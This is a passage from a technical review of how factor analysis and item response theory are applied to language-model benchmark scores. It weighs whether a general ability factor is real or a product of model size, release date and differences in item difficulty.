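| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Bifactor model, chosen after others failed | General factor (66%) and one group factor |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 benchmarks | Factor analysis, Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight factors |
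| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components, parallel analysis | One component (about half), a second borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components, Kaiser's rule | One component, 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor |
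| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | IRT for each benchmark, then factor analysis with parallel analysis and fit indices | Three factors, 77% |
| Ai2 | 100 | Over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks | Multidimensional IRT | Two main dimensions |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A factor can appear only if several tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor based on four tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and the Artificial Analysis benchmarks include nothing similar. Ai2 found safety to be one of two dimensions partly because ten of its 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and it warns that another selection could produce other dimensions. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard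 benchmarks, but one part of it, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to be confident, but a general factor across the benchmarks that developers like to report may not extend to tests they have never tried to improve on.

The range of models tested also matters. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but cautions that such figures depend on which models were tested. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in capability in the same order. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only recent models.

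Suppose, for example, that a model's score on each of four benchmarks is the sum of its general ability and a benchmark-specific part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 9 across the models, any two benchmarks correlate at 0.9, and the first principal component holds 92.5% of the variance. If an analyst keeps only models of similar strength, so that general ability has a variance of 1, the correlations fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%, even though the same abilities produce the scores.

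This complicates Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following half-year, and 64% among those released since September 2024. Krakauer links the decline to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, which may have added a second dimension. But a narrower range of ability would produce a similar decline, and the range probably did narrow, since the best models were approaching full marks on several benchmarks. The groups were also small, with eight, seven and four models. Four models can vary along at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance. When Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above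 90%. Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

Krakauer also looks for specialization beneath the general factor by removing the first component from the five-benchmark table and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. That average is mostly a result of arithmetic, because the first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero must have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate-level science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing code, at 0.53. This pattern was only partly stable, as the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the first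 two of the periods above.

Averaging items into benchmark scores makes a general factor look stronger. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 items each, and any two items correlate at 0.10, whether or not they come from the same benchmark. If we analyze the items individually, the first component explains about 10% of the variance. But averaging cancels most of the noise in single items, so the two benchmark scores correlate at 0.92 and their first component explains 96%. The shares of variance that different studies report are not comparable unless the scores they analyze are about equally reliable. Ilić and Gignac saw a mild version of this effect, with an average correlation of 0.63 among their six shortest tests and 0.73 among all twelve. Averaging can also hide sub-abilities completely. If every benchmark had the same mixture of two kinds of item, a factor analysis of the benchmark scores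 could not separate them.

The rule for keeping factors explains much of the gap between one factor and eight. Kaiser's rule is lenient when a table has nearly as many columns as rows. In a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, the size of the one in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3.2, and more than a dozen would exceed the rule's cutoff of 1. Passing Kaiser's rule is therefore weak evidence for the smaller of the eight factors, although their stability when models are removed is some evidence for them.

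Parallel analysis can err the other way, because a strong first factor raises the threshold for the second. Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. But the first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, which left an average of only 0.22 for each of the other eleven eigenvalues. If the analysis first removed the general factor, as Dobriban and Owen recommend, the threshold would drop to roughly 0.4 and the second factor would probably exceed it. Exceeding it would not prove that a second ability exists, because a single unusual benchmark could produce the same eigenvalue, and one of the twelve did stand apart from the others when Zhu grouped them by similarity. Ilić and Gignac had the same problem.

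Some of the remaining disagreement comes from describing similar results in different ways. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with one another at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A single higher-order factor reproduces all three correlations if comprehension loads on it at 1.00, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43. On that description, the comprehension tests measure general ability, while the reasoning and language modelling tests each also measure a separate ability. This is close to the bifactor model of Ilić and Gignac, though the two studies differ on which tests need an extra factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* assumes uncorrelated factors, which rules out a general factor above them, so its eight skills do not directly contradict the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

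### One factor that is not enough for prediction

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict new scores better than a single number does. Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and used a linear method to predict its scores from either the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks or three factors drawn from them. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors for every split of the data, leaving out the models whose scores were being predicted.

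The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. With each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The average gain on the eight other benchmarks was 0.048, so the improvement was not specific to paid work. The work benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own in the structural test, but in the predictive test a single index left out useful information about nearly all the benchmarks.

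Zhu attributes the disagreement to the two tests' different standards. With 96 rows, a second factor needs a large eigenvalue to be distinguishable from noise, but a small improvement in prediction is detectable if it is consistent. Prediction is therefore better for detecting that one number isn't enough, but it doesn't show how many are needed, because two, three, four and five factors all predict better than the single index.

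When Zhu replaced the linear methods with ones based on decision trees, the single index did better than the three factors, which weakens the predictive result. The tree methods were less accurate overall, so this may mean little, but it could also mean that some of the apparent extra structure comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. If one ability drives both an easy benchmark and a hard one, scores on the easy one level off while scores on the hard one are still rising, so the relation between them is a curve. A linear method can use extra factors to approximate that curve, whereas a tree method can follow it using one index.

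### Factors and scale

Showing that abilities appear at different scales requires comparing each factor with scale, because even a reliable count of factors would not show this. Two of these studies make that comparison, using model size.

Burnell and colleagues conclude that model size matters more for comprehension than for reasoning or language modelling, because the logarithm of size correlated with comprehension at 0.70, with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.49. The evidence is thin, because the 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension and 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning). Size might even act only through the higher-order factor described above. It would then correlate with reasoning at 0.36 and with language modelling at 0.30, and both values lie inside the intervals. Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions, separates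 the factors more clearly, correlating with reasoning at 0.44 and with language modelling at −0.50. That is some evidence for distinct abilities, but it comes from differences in how the models were trained rather than in their size.

A correlation also can't identify an entry scale, the model size at which an ability appears, because it measures only how closely a factor follows size along a straight line. Two abilities that jump at different sizes can have the same correlation with size if one jump is as far below the middle of the range as the other is above it.

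Ilić and Gignac plotted their two factors against the number of parameters. General ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and improved gradually from 30 to 80 billion. The knowledge and reading factor also rose steeply up to 10 or 15 billion, but then fluctuated, and above 45 billion it had essentially no relation to size. The plots suggest that the knowledge and reading factor stops growing at a smaller model size than general ability, but not that either ability appears later than the other, since both rose most over the same range.

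In a bifactor model, the knowledge and reading factor contains only what the general factor leaves unexplained, so a flat curve means that large models have no extra advantage on those tests, not that their scores stopped improving. Ilić and Gignac used the number of parameters instead of its logarithm. Going from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters is a 100-fold increase, while going from 10 to 80 billion is only an 8-fold increase, so steady progress with each tenfold increase would also look steep at first and gradual later. Half of their models had fewer than about 7 billion parameters and only ten had more than 80 billion, so there is little evidence about abilities that first appear at the largest sizes.

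Two of the 2026 studies use release date instead of scale. In Krakauer's five-benchmark table, removing the trend over time lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's three-factor solution, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no change. Release date is a poor substitute for scale because newer models also have better data and training methods, and it can't give an entry scale in parameters or compute. For recent models it is often the only option, since most developers no longer publish the sizes of their leading models.

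## Is the dominant factor an ability, or a stand-in for model size?

A factor that rises with model size could be a general ability that larger models have more of, or it could just reflect size itself. If scores on two tests both improve with size, they will correlate across models of very different sizes, even if the skills behind them have nothing else in common.

Suppose twelve benchmarks test twelve separate skills, and the models' sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Each score is the base-10 logarithm of size plus an independent part with a variance of 0.25. The logarithm of size has a variance of 0.75, so any two benchmarks correlate at 0.75. The first principal component explains 77% of the variance, about as much as in several studies of real leaderboards. Among models of the same size, the benchmarks don't correlate at all.

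Release date can have the same effect. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models good at everything, which inflates correlations between benchmarks. *From Parameters to Performance*, a 2025 study of language models' structure, reports that size and release date are the two properties most strongly related to benchmark scores.

### Subtracting size from the scores

Kearns (2025) makes the most direct attempt to separate model size from ability, in a master's thesis titled *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The data are the scores of 4,395 open models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to spotting sarcasm. The models have from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. When the creators of BIG-Bench Hard selected its problems, no language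 model had beaten the average human on them.

Kearns fitted a logistic curve to each subtask, in which accuracy rises from the guessing rate with the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained 12% of the variance on a puzzle about who is lying, and 52% on a task that asks which misspelling of a film or band name is funny. The other subtasks fell in between. Kearns then subtracted the accuracy that each model's size predicted and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the subtraction and six after it.

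The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 understates the role of size. If size accounts for a share ρ of the variance in each of two subtasks that correlate at r, the residuals correlate at

(r − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With r = 0.64 and a share of 0.31, the correlation left after removing size is 0.48. On this rough calculation, size produces 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half. The remaining correlation is still fairly high because removing size also reduces the subtasks' variance. But size clearly doesn't explain everything, since nineteen subtasks that all correlated at 0.48 would still have a first component with about half of the total variance.

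Some of that remainder probably still reflects scale. Two 7-billion-parameter models have the same size in this analysis even if one was trained on ten times as much text, and so used ten times the compute. Any gains from the extra text stay in the residuals and raise scores on many subtasks together. Subtracting only the effect of parameter count therefore leaves a larger general factor than subtracting the effect of scale as a whole would.

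Adjusting for release date gives similar results. In Krakauer's five-benchmark table, date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After Krakauer removed a linear trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. Zhu found that date explained about half of the variance in the first factor. Zhu had predicted that adjusting for date would lower that factor's share of common variance by at least 15 percentage points, and the actual drop was slightly smaller. Training compute added little after the adjustment for date. All of these adjustments weakened the dominant factor without removing it.

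### A factor model with a size term

Kearns also built size into the factor model itself, in what he calls the structured capabilities model. Each subtask score is a weighted sum of five factors plus error, as in ordinary factor analysis, but each factor now depends partly on size:

f_k = w_k·log(N) + u_k

Here N is the number of parameters, w_k measures how strongly factor k grows with size, and u_k is the part of the factor that size doesn't explain. Because accuracy tends to follow a logistic curve, Kearns also transformed the scores with a logit transformation, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. On a subtask with guessing rate c, an accuracy B becomes log((B − c)/(1 − B)), up to a constant and a scale.

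He fitted four versions, with and without the transformation and with and without the size term. The table shows the three whose factors he describes. Each share is a proportion of the variance that the five factors explain together. Each R² value is the proportion of a factor's variance that a logistic curve in size explains.

| Scores | Size term | Shares of the largest factors | R² with size | RMSEA |
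|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 | 0.068 |

Kearns compares the first row with the last, where the factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance has disappeared. He concludes that the factor was illusory, a proxy for model size. He draws the same conclusion about the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

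This is hard to accept given the middle row, where transforming the scores alone broke up the dominant factor. Adding the size term afterwards changed almost nothing. Even the first two factors probably only switched order, since their shares are nearly equal and their R² values roughly swapped.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the size term could have removed a general factor. The term splits each factor into a part that size predicts and a part that it doesn't, and both parts still contribute to the scores, so size isn't subtracted from the factors. The model without the term already lets the factors correlate for any reason, including a shared dependence on size, so the two models can produce exactly the same correlations between subtasks. In the last row, the three largest factors all still grow with size.

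A general factor can also be present when the factors have more even shares of the variance. In the earlier example with two mathematics and two reading benchmarks, the first unrotated factor had 81% of the common variance, and a varimax rotation changed this to 50% for each factor without changing the correlations between benchmarks. Kearns's three factors all rise with model size, so they probably correlate with one another, and a higher-order general factor could explain those correlations.

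The reason the transformation mattered so much is less clear. If a single ability produced a logistic curve on every subtask, straightening the curves should have strengthened the dominant factor instead of splitting it, so the split may reflect real differences between subtasks. But the transformation also magnifies small differences near the guessing rate. On four-option questions, going from 26% to 30% correct changes the transformed score about eight times as much as going from 60% to 64%, and for weak models much of that change is luck. A different rotation of the transformed data could also explain part of the split.

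### Fit and prediction

Adding the size term made the statistical model fit slightly worse by the usual measures, RMSEA and chi-squared, which are higher when the fit is worse. RMSEA rose from 0.0876 to 0.0894 on the raw scores and from 0.0623 to 0.0679 on the transformed scores, where chi-squared also rose from 1,547 to 2,127. The model with the size term allows size to affect the 19 subtasks only through five factors, and the extra misfit suggests that size also affects some subtasks in other ways. But with a sample of 4,395 AI models, even a small discrepancy produces a large chi-squared.

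The argument for the size term is based on AIC and BIC, which penalize extra parameters. Lower values are better, and adding the term lowered the AIC on the transformed data from 222,038 to 218,743. Kearns points out that AIC values for raw and transformed scores aren't comparable, because the transformation changes the units in which the likelihood is calculated. The raw-score model with a size term therefore isn't better just because its AIC is lower, at −220,369.

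Comparing the AIC with and without the size term on the same scores is legitimate, but it doesn't test whether the general factor is a proxy for size. The plain model gives the likelihood of the scores, while the structured model gives their likelihood given size. Knowing any variable that correlates with the scores makes them easier to predict. The improvement of 3,295 points is about what we would expect if the 19 scores together explained 53% of the variance in log size. An equally correlated variable, such as release date in some populations, could lower the AIC just as much. The result confirms the undisputed point that size and performance are closely related.

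Kearns also tested prediction. He hid each subtask in turn, estimated the AI models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lower-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between those abilities and scores on the hidden subtask. He then predicted how the top 20% would score on that subtask. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model was more accurate than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

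The difference from principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated samples, although they come from the same subtasks. A paired test on the errors Kearns reports is more sensitive, but the difference is still not significant (p is about 0.18). One subtask, which asks when a person could have been free during the day, accounts for 70% of the advantage. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99.

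Even a clear win for the factor model over principal components would not have shown that the size term helps, because other differences between the methods could also affect the predictions. Kearns extracted the principal components from raw scores and the factors from transformed ones, and principal components have no separate error term for each subtask. Testing the size term would require comparison with a factor model of the transformed scores that leaves out size. The poor result for size alone is more informative, because it means scores on the other subtasks contain a lot of information about a model that its parameter count does not.

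### Remove size, or keep it?

Researchers who want to know how abilities are organised have good reason to remove the effect of model size. If mathematics and reading correlate only because the population includes both tiny and huge models, the correlation is little evidence that the two share a mechanism. Removing the common trend can also reveal groups of related benchmarks that the trend obscures. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same domain and 0.68 between benchmarks in different domains, a small difference. If a common trend accounted for 60% of the variance in every benchmark, removing it with the same formula as before would change these figures to 0.48 and 0.20.

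The objection is that size and ability aren't competing explanations of scores. A larger model scores higher because training has given it abilities that a smaller one lacks, so subtracting the effect of size also subtracts those abilities. Zhu makes a similar point about release date, describing the component that tracks it as containing "real progress". Ruan and colleagues also keep the effect of scale in their analysis. Their first component explains nearly 80% of the variation among the models they studied, and they interpret the components as directions in which capabilities vary with scale.

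Kearns's most interesting result also depends on keeping model size in the analysis. His three main factors rise at different model sizes. The earliest loads most on simple counting, reading dates and evaluating short logical formulas. The next loads on sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes, and to a lesser extent on logical deduction. The last appears mostly in the largest models and loads on tasks that require keeping track of many steps, such as following a series of swaps. Sub-abilities that emerge at different scales would be expected to produce this pattern, but an exploratory analysis of one multiple-choice benchmark can't establish that the factors are skills, and the third factor's tasks may simply be harder.

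A small example shows how removing size can erase such a pattern. Five models differ only in training compute. Subtasks A1 and A2 need a sub-ability with an entry scale of 10^21.5 operations, and B1 and B2 need one with an entry scale of 10^22.5. Both sub-abilities follow logistic curves with a slope of 4.

| Training compute | A1 and A2 | B1 and B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 10^21.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
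| 10^22 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10^22.5 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 10^23 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The two A subtasks correlate perfectly with each other, as do the two B subtasks, while an A and a B subtask correlate at 0.74. A factor analysis of these scores would tend to separate the pairs. But if an analyst fits a logistic curve to each subtask and subtracts it, as Kearns did before correlating the residuals, every residual is zero because the curves fit exactly. In real data, only noise would remain. The analysis can no longer detect either sub-ability, because the only evidence of them was the compute at which each appeared.

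Subtracting a straight line gives a completely different result. Scores on A rise early and level off, while scores on B start flat and rise late, so their residuals bend in opposite directions and correlate at −0.98. The pairs now look like opposites, although no model in the table is better at one sub-ability at the expense of the other. Krakauer and Zhu both subtracted straight lines, and benchmarks level off at different dates, so this may have affected their residuals. After Krakauer's adjustment, school arithmetic correlated with writing code at 0.90, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science at 0.86, but school arithmetic correlated with graduate-level science at only 0.47. These groups could reflect shared skills, or partly reflect when scores on each benchmark rose most steeply.

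The sub-abilities would survive the subtraction if some models had more or less of them than their compute predicts. Suppose the population includes a second model at 10^22.5 operations, trained on text that exercises the B skill heavily, which scores 0.88 on both B subtasks instead of 0.50. Subtracting the typical curve would leave a residual of 0.38 on B1 and B2 and zero on A1 and A2. With enough models like this, the B subtasks would still form a separate factor after the analyst removed the effect of compute. A group that survives has support that doesn't come from size. If a group disappears, however, the analyst can't tell whether the sub-ability never existed or whether every model acquired it at the same scale.

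## Can differences in difficulty look like separate abilities?

Scores on equally hard items tend to correlate across models even if the items need different skills, so factor analysis can group them into what is called a difficulty factor. This is clearest when a single ability determines every answer, without any luck. Each model then passes every item below its own level and fails every item above it. Items that fit this pattern form a Guttman scale.

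Suppose that 90% of models pass an easy addition problem, 80% an easy history question, 20% a hard addition problem and 10% a hard history question, and that a model that passes one of these items always passes the easier ones too. For an easier item with pass rate p and a harder one with pass rate q, the share of models that pass both is simply q. The correlation between the two columns of 0s and 1s is then

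r = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) )

| | Easy addition (90%) | Easy history (80%) | Hard addition (20%) | Hard history (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy addition | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Easy history | 0.67 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Hard addition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hard history | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

The two easy items correlate at 0.67, and so do the two hard ones, but the two addition problems correlate at only 0.17. The eigenvalues are 2.02, 1.32, 0.34 and 0.31, so Kaiser's rule keeps two factors, which rotation turns into an easy factor and a hard factor. An analyst would probably distrust factors that mix addition with history. But if both easy items had been about addition and both hard ones about history, the same results would have looked like evidence of separate addition and history abilities.

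### One ability, many components

The effect is easiest to calculate with many items of evenly spaced difficulty. Let an item's threshold t be the share of models too weak to pass it, and suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model passes two items with thresholds s and t if it is above the higher threshold, which happens with probability 1 − max(s,t). Subtracting the product of the two pass rates, (1 − s)(1 − t), gives the covariance of the items:

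cov(s,t) = min(s,t) − st

The k-th principal component of this covariance has weights proportional to sin(kπt) and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%. The weights on the first all have the same sign, so it looks like a general factor. The second has positive weights on the easier half of the items and negative weights on the harder half. The third gives items of medium difficulty the opposite sign from the easiest and hardest items.

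If the analyst standardizes the items first and so works with correlations, the shares become 1/(k(k + 1)), or 50%, 17% and 8% for k = 1, 2 and 3. With a finite number of items J, the k-th eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is (J + 1)/(k(k + 1)). For 100 items, nine eigenvalues exceed 1, so an analyst using Kaiser's rule would find nine abilities where there is only one.

These are applications of known results about human tests. Zwick (1986) showed in *Some Properties of the Pearson Correlation Matrix of Guttman-Scalable Items* that the correlations and their eigenvalues are simple functions of the number of items if scores are uniformly distributed and each difficulty level has the same number of items. Davis-Stober, Doignon and Suck (2015) derived the corresponding trigonometric formulas for covariances in *A Note on the Eigensystem of the Covariance Matrix*. Neither paper discusses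 language models, but the same algebra applies to them.

Rotation makes differences in difficulty look even more like separate abilities. The table below shows how five items from a test with many items load on the first two components of the correlation matrix, before and after a varimax rotation.

| Models that pass | First component | Second component | Rotated "easy" factor | Rotated "hard" factor |
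|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.52 | −0.54 | −0.01 | 0.75 |

Apart from the item in the middle, this is close to the simple structure that analysts look for.

Luck in real answers weakens the effect. Suppose ability accounts for only half of the variance in the hidden responses behind each answer. Two items that 90% of models pass then correlate at 0.25, while an item that 90% pass and an item that 10% pass correlate at 0.10. Equally hard items still group together, but in a small population of models the difference would be hard to distinguish from noise.

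### The horseshoe

A difficulty factor also shows up in the positions of the models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, studied the same mathematics in politics. They measured how often each pair of 401 members of the United States House of Representatives disagreed across 669 votes in 2005. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places members on a map so that the distances match the disagreements. To explain the result, they assumed that every member has a position on a left-right line and that every bill has a cut-point on that line separating its supporters from its opponents. The cut-point works like the threshold of a test item, except that supporters are to its left for liberal bills and to its right for conservative bills.

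The members in this theory lie on a straight line, but the map bends it into a horseshoe. The first coordinate rises steadily from one end of the line to the other, while the second rises until the middle and then falls. The real votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party, and principal component analysis of the votes gave a similar picture. Diaconis and colleagues mention other examples, including an ecological survey of Belgium in which the horseshoe closely followed altitude.

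In the one-ability test, let x be a language model's strength, from −1 for the weakest model to 1 for the strongest. A model's score on the first component of the correlation matrix is proportional to x, and its score on the second is proportional to 1 − 3x². The two scores are uncorrelated, even though the first determines the second. Models of medium strength score highest on the second component because they pass the easy items and fail the hard ones.

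After the rotation, the weakest, median and strongest models score −2.8, 0.8 and −0.4 on the easy factor, and 0.4, −0.8 and 2.8 on the hard factor. If ability grows with scale, scores on the easy factor rise mostly among small models and scores on the hard factor mostly among large ones. Two sub-abilities that start to improve at different model sizes would produce much the same plot. Kearns found three factors that rise at different model sizes, but they are therefore weaker evidence for sub-abilities than they seem. His logit transformation should, however, have removed some of the curvature that creates difficulty factors.

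Psychometricians have known about this problem since at least 1941, when J. P. Guilford reported factors in a test of musical pitch that seemed to follow difficulty. That year, George Ferguson argued that items of unequal difficulty can produce several factors even if they all measure one thing. In the 1960s, Roderick McDonald traced the extra factors to linear methods, which need several factors to approximate one curved relation between ability and success.

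### When every model learns in the same order

Conversely, separate skills can look like one ability. Under the quantization hypotheses, all models learn the same list of skills in the same order. Each model's row of the response matrix then depends only on how far down the list that model is, so a single number per model reproduces the matrix, even if the skills are as different as adding and spelling. The matrix is a Guttman scale, as it would be if one ability were growing and the items differed only in difficulty.

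This holds whether skills appear abruptly or gradually. Suppose the chance of success on each item rises with scale along a curve of any shape, and models of the same scale differ only by luck. Then scale alone predicts everything predictable about the table, and an analyst can call scale "ability" without changing any predictions.

In this situation, the number of factors doesn't show how many skills there are. With evenly spaced thresholds, the first three components have shares of 50%, 17% and 8% whether the list contains one skill tested at a hundred levels or a hundred skills. The way the factors group the items may not match the skills either. In the table of addition and history items, even if the models had learned two real skills, each in an easy and a hard form, the factors would still have separated easy items from hard ones.

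Separating skills from difficulty therefore requires models that learned tasks in different orders. Minniti and colleagues produced such models by training small networks on parity tasks, but the language models that Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked learned tasks in largely similar orders. If that result generalizes, most of the variation in a typical population of models comes from how far each model has progressed through a similar order, and only the remaining variation can distinguish skills.

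### Tetrachoric correlations and guessing

The oldest remedy is to replace ordinary correlations with tetrachoric ones, which estimate the correlation between the hidden continuous responses behind two right-or-wrong items. In the table of addition and history items, no model passes a harder item while failing an easier one, so every tetrachoric correlation is 1. Factor analysis then finds one factor, as it should if there is one ability.

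Guessing on multiple-choice questions undermines this remedy, because a right answer no longer means that the hidden response exceeded a threshold. Suppose that one ability still decides which answers a model knows, that 80% of models know the answer to each easy question and 20% the answer to each hard one, and that models that don't know guess among four options. The pass rates are then 85% and 40%. Two easy questions have a tetrachoric correlation of about 0.92, two hard ones about 0.56, and an easy and a hard one about 0.26. The difficulty factors reappear, although there is only one ability, because guesses make up half of the right answers on the hard questions but only about 6% on the easy ones. An analyst can correct for guessing, but needs to know how often guesses succeed on each question, which can exceed one in four because models often rule out some options first.

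Tetrachoric correlations also need many models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, calculated them for the 57 subjects of MMLU, using right-or-wrong results for about 79 models from HELM. When they fitted one factor to each subject, the root mean square residual was between 0.26 and 0.64, far above the usual limit of 0.08. When they instead used the probabilities that about 6,480 models gave to the right option, the residuals fell to between 0.07 and 0.20. The two sets of results differ in both format and number of models, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but much of the misfit in the smaller set is probably noise.

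### Modelling difficulty directly

Item response theory already allows for differences in difficulty, so one ability is enough to fit items that differ only in difficulty, as long as the curve relating ability to success has the right shape. If the shape is wrong, a second ability in a multidimensional version can make up for the misfit. On four-option questions, for instance, weak models' success rate levels off near 25%, while the standard curve continues down towards zero.

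Even with suitable curves, the extra abilities an analysis finds may not be separate skills. Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory*, analysed the answers of 4,716 university students to a 30-question physics test. The best number of factors was nine by AIC, six by BIC and five by RMSEA, while a plot of the eigenvalues suggested three or four. Many of the strongest loadings belonged to pairs of nearly identical questions or to questions that shared an introductory text, where a student who misread the text would get several wrong. After Stewart and colleagues removed these, six factors remained, but they had little to do with the structure of Newtonian mechanics. Language-model benchmarks also contain questions that share a passage or a template, and most studies of them include far fewer models than this study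 had students.

A better fit to the same answers used to fit a model is also weak evidence for more abilities. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) fitted several IRT models to their test set, which contained the answers of 112 language models to 3,000 questions from ten benchmarks. An IRT model with 64 abilities reproduced 89% of the answers, compared with 82% for one with a single ability. They attribute the gap to the limits of a single ability. But the 64-ability model has about 202,000 adjustable parameters for only 336,000 answers, compared with about 6,000 in the single-ability model, so it could also fit much of the random variation in the data.

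### Using answer probabilities

For many multiple-choice tests, researchers can record the probability that a model assigns to the right option, not just whether its answer was right. Takayama and Shimizu developed a way to combine the two kinds of data. They assume that both have the same expected value at a given ability, and treat a probability of 0.7 as seven tenths of a right answer when fitting the item's curve. Probabilities are less affected by luck, so they are more informative. In simulations that began with right-or-wrong results for 100 models, adding probabilities for 50 more models improved the estimates of item difficulty and discrimination slightly more than adding right-or-wrong results for another 100.

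In another simulation, they used a single ability to generate results for 100 models on 100 items of varying difficulty. They ranked the models on each item by their exact probabilities of answering correctly, converted the ranks to normally distributed scores and correlated those scores. The first component held 100% of the variance. A model with more ability has a higher probability on every item, so the models' order is the same on all items, and ranks ignore the curvature that would otherwise create extra factors. When they instead drew right-or-wrong answers from those probabilities, the first component of the tetrachoric correlations held only 49%. The other 51% came from luck rather than a second ability, because the items' discriminations were such that ability accounted for about half of the variance in the average item. A low share for the first component is therefore poor evidence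 of several abilities unless the analyst knows how much luck the data contain.

Real probabilities gave different results from the simulated ones. In the combined MMLU data, which consist mostly of probabilities, the first component explained 64% of the variance in high school psychology but only 21% in high school mathematics and 26% in abstract algebra. In algebra, it was only 1.7 times as large as the second component. The items in these subjects do not all rank the models in the same order, so something besides one ability must affect the results. In high school mathematics, it may not be skill, because 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. Many of the models were probably close to guessing, and a guessing model's probabilities can reflect biases such as favouring a particular answer letter.

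In high school government and politics, an easier subject, models with similar average probabilities fell into separate bands of estimated ability, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. Two models with the same average can have different estimated abilities only if they do well on different items. Model families may therefore learn different things first, or they may just differ in how confidently they answer.

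Probabilities also have practical limits. Some developers don't release them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for each option. Ranking also magnifies small measurement errors, because tiny fluctuations decide the order on an item where nearly every model is almost certain of the right answer. And if all models learned the same skills in the same order, the first component would again explain 100% of the variance, even with exact probabilities and however many skills there were.

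### Hard passes and easy failures

A more direct approach is to count the models that pass a hard item but fail an easy one. In a Guttman scale there are none. Luck produces some even with one ability, but the Rasch model predicts how many. Among models that pass exactly one of two items,

(number that pass only the easy item) / (number that pass only the hard item) ≈ e^(difficulty gap)

In the Rasch model, items differ only in difficulty. Among models that pass exactly one of two items, the ratio of those that pass the easy item to those that pass the hard one should therefore be the same for weak and strong models. If the difficulties differ by 2 logits, about 88% of these models should pass the easy item and 12% the hard one. If the split is 88 to 12 among general models but 40 to 60 among models trained mostly on code, differences in overall ability can't explain it. Psychometricians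 call this differential item functioning. When items also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability, the ratio can change with ability, so the analyst has to compare groups of similar strength.

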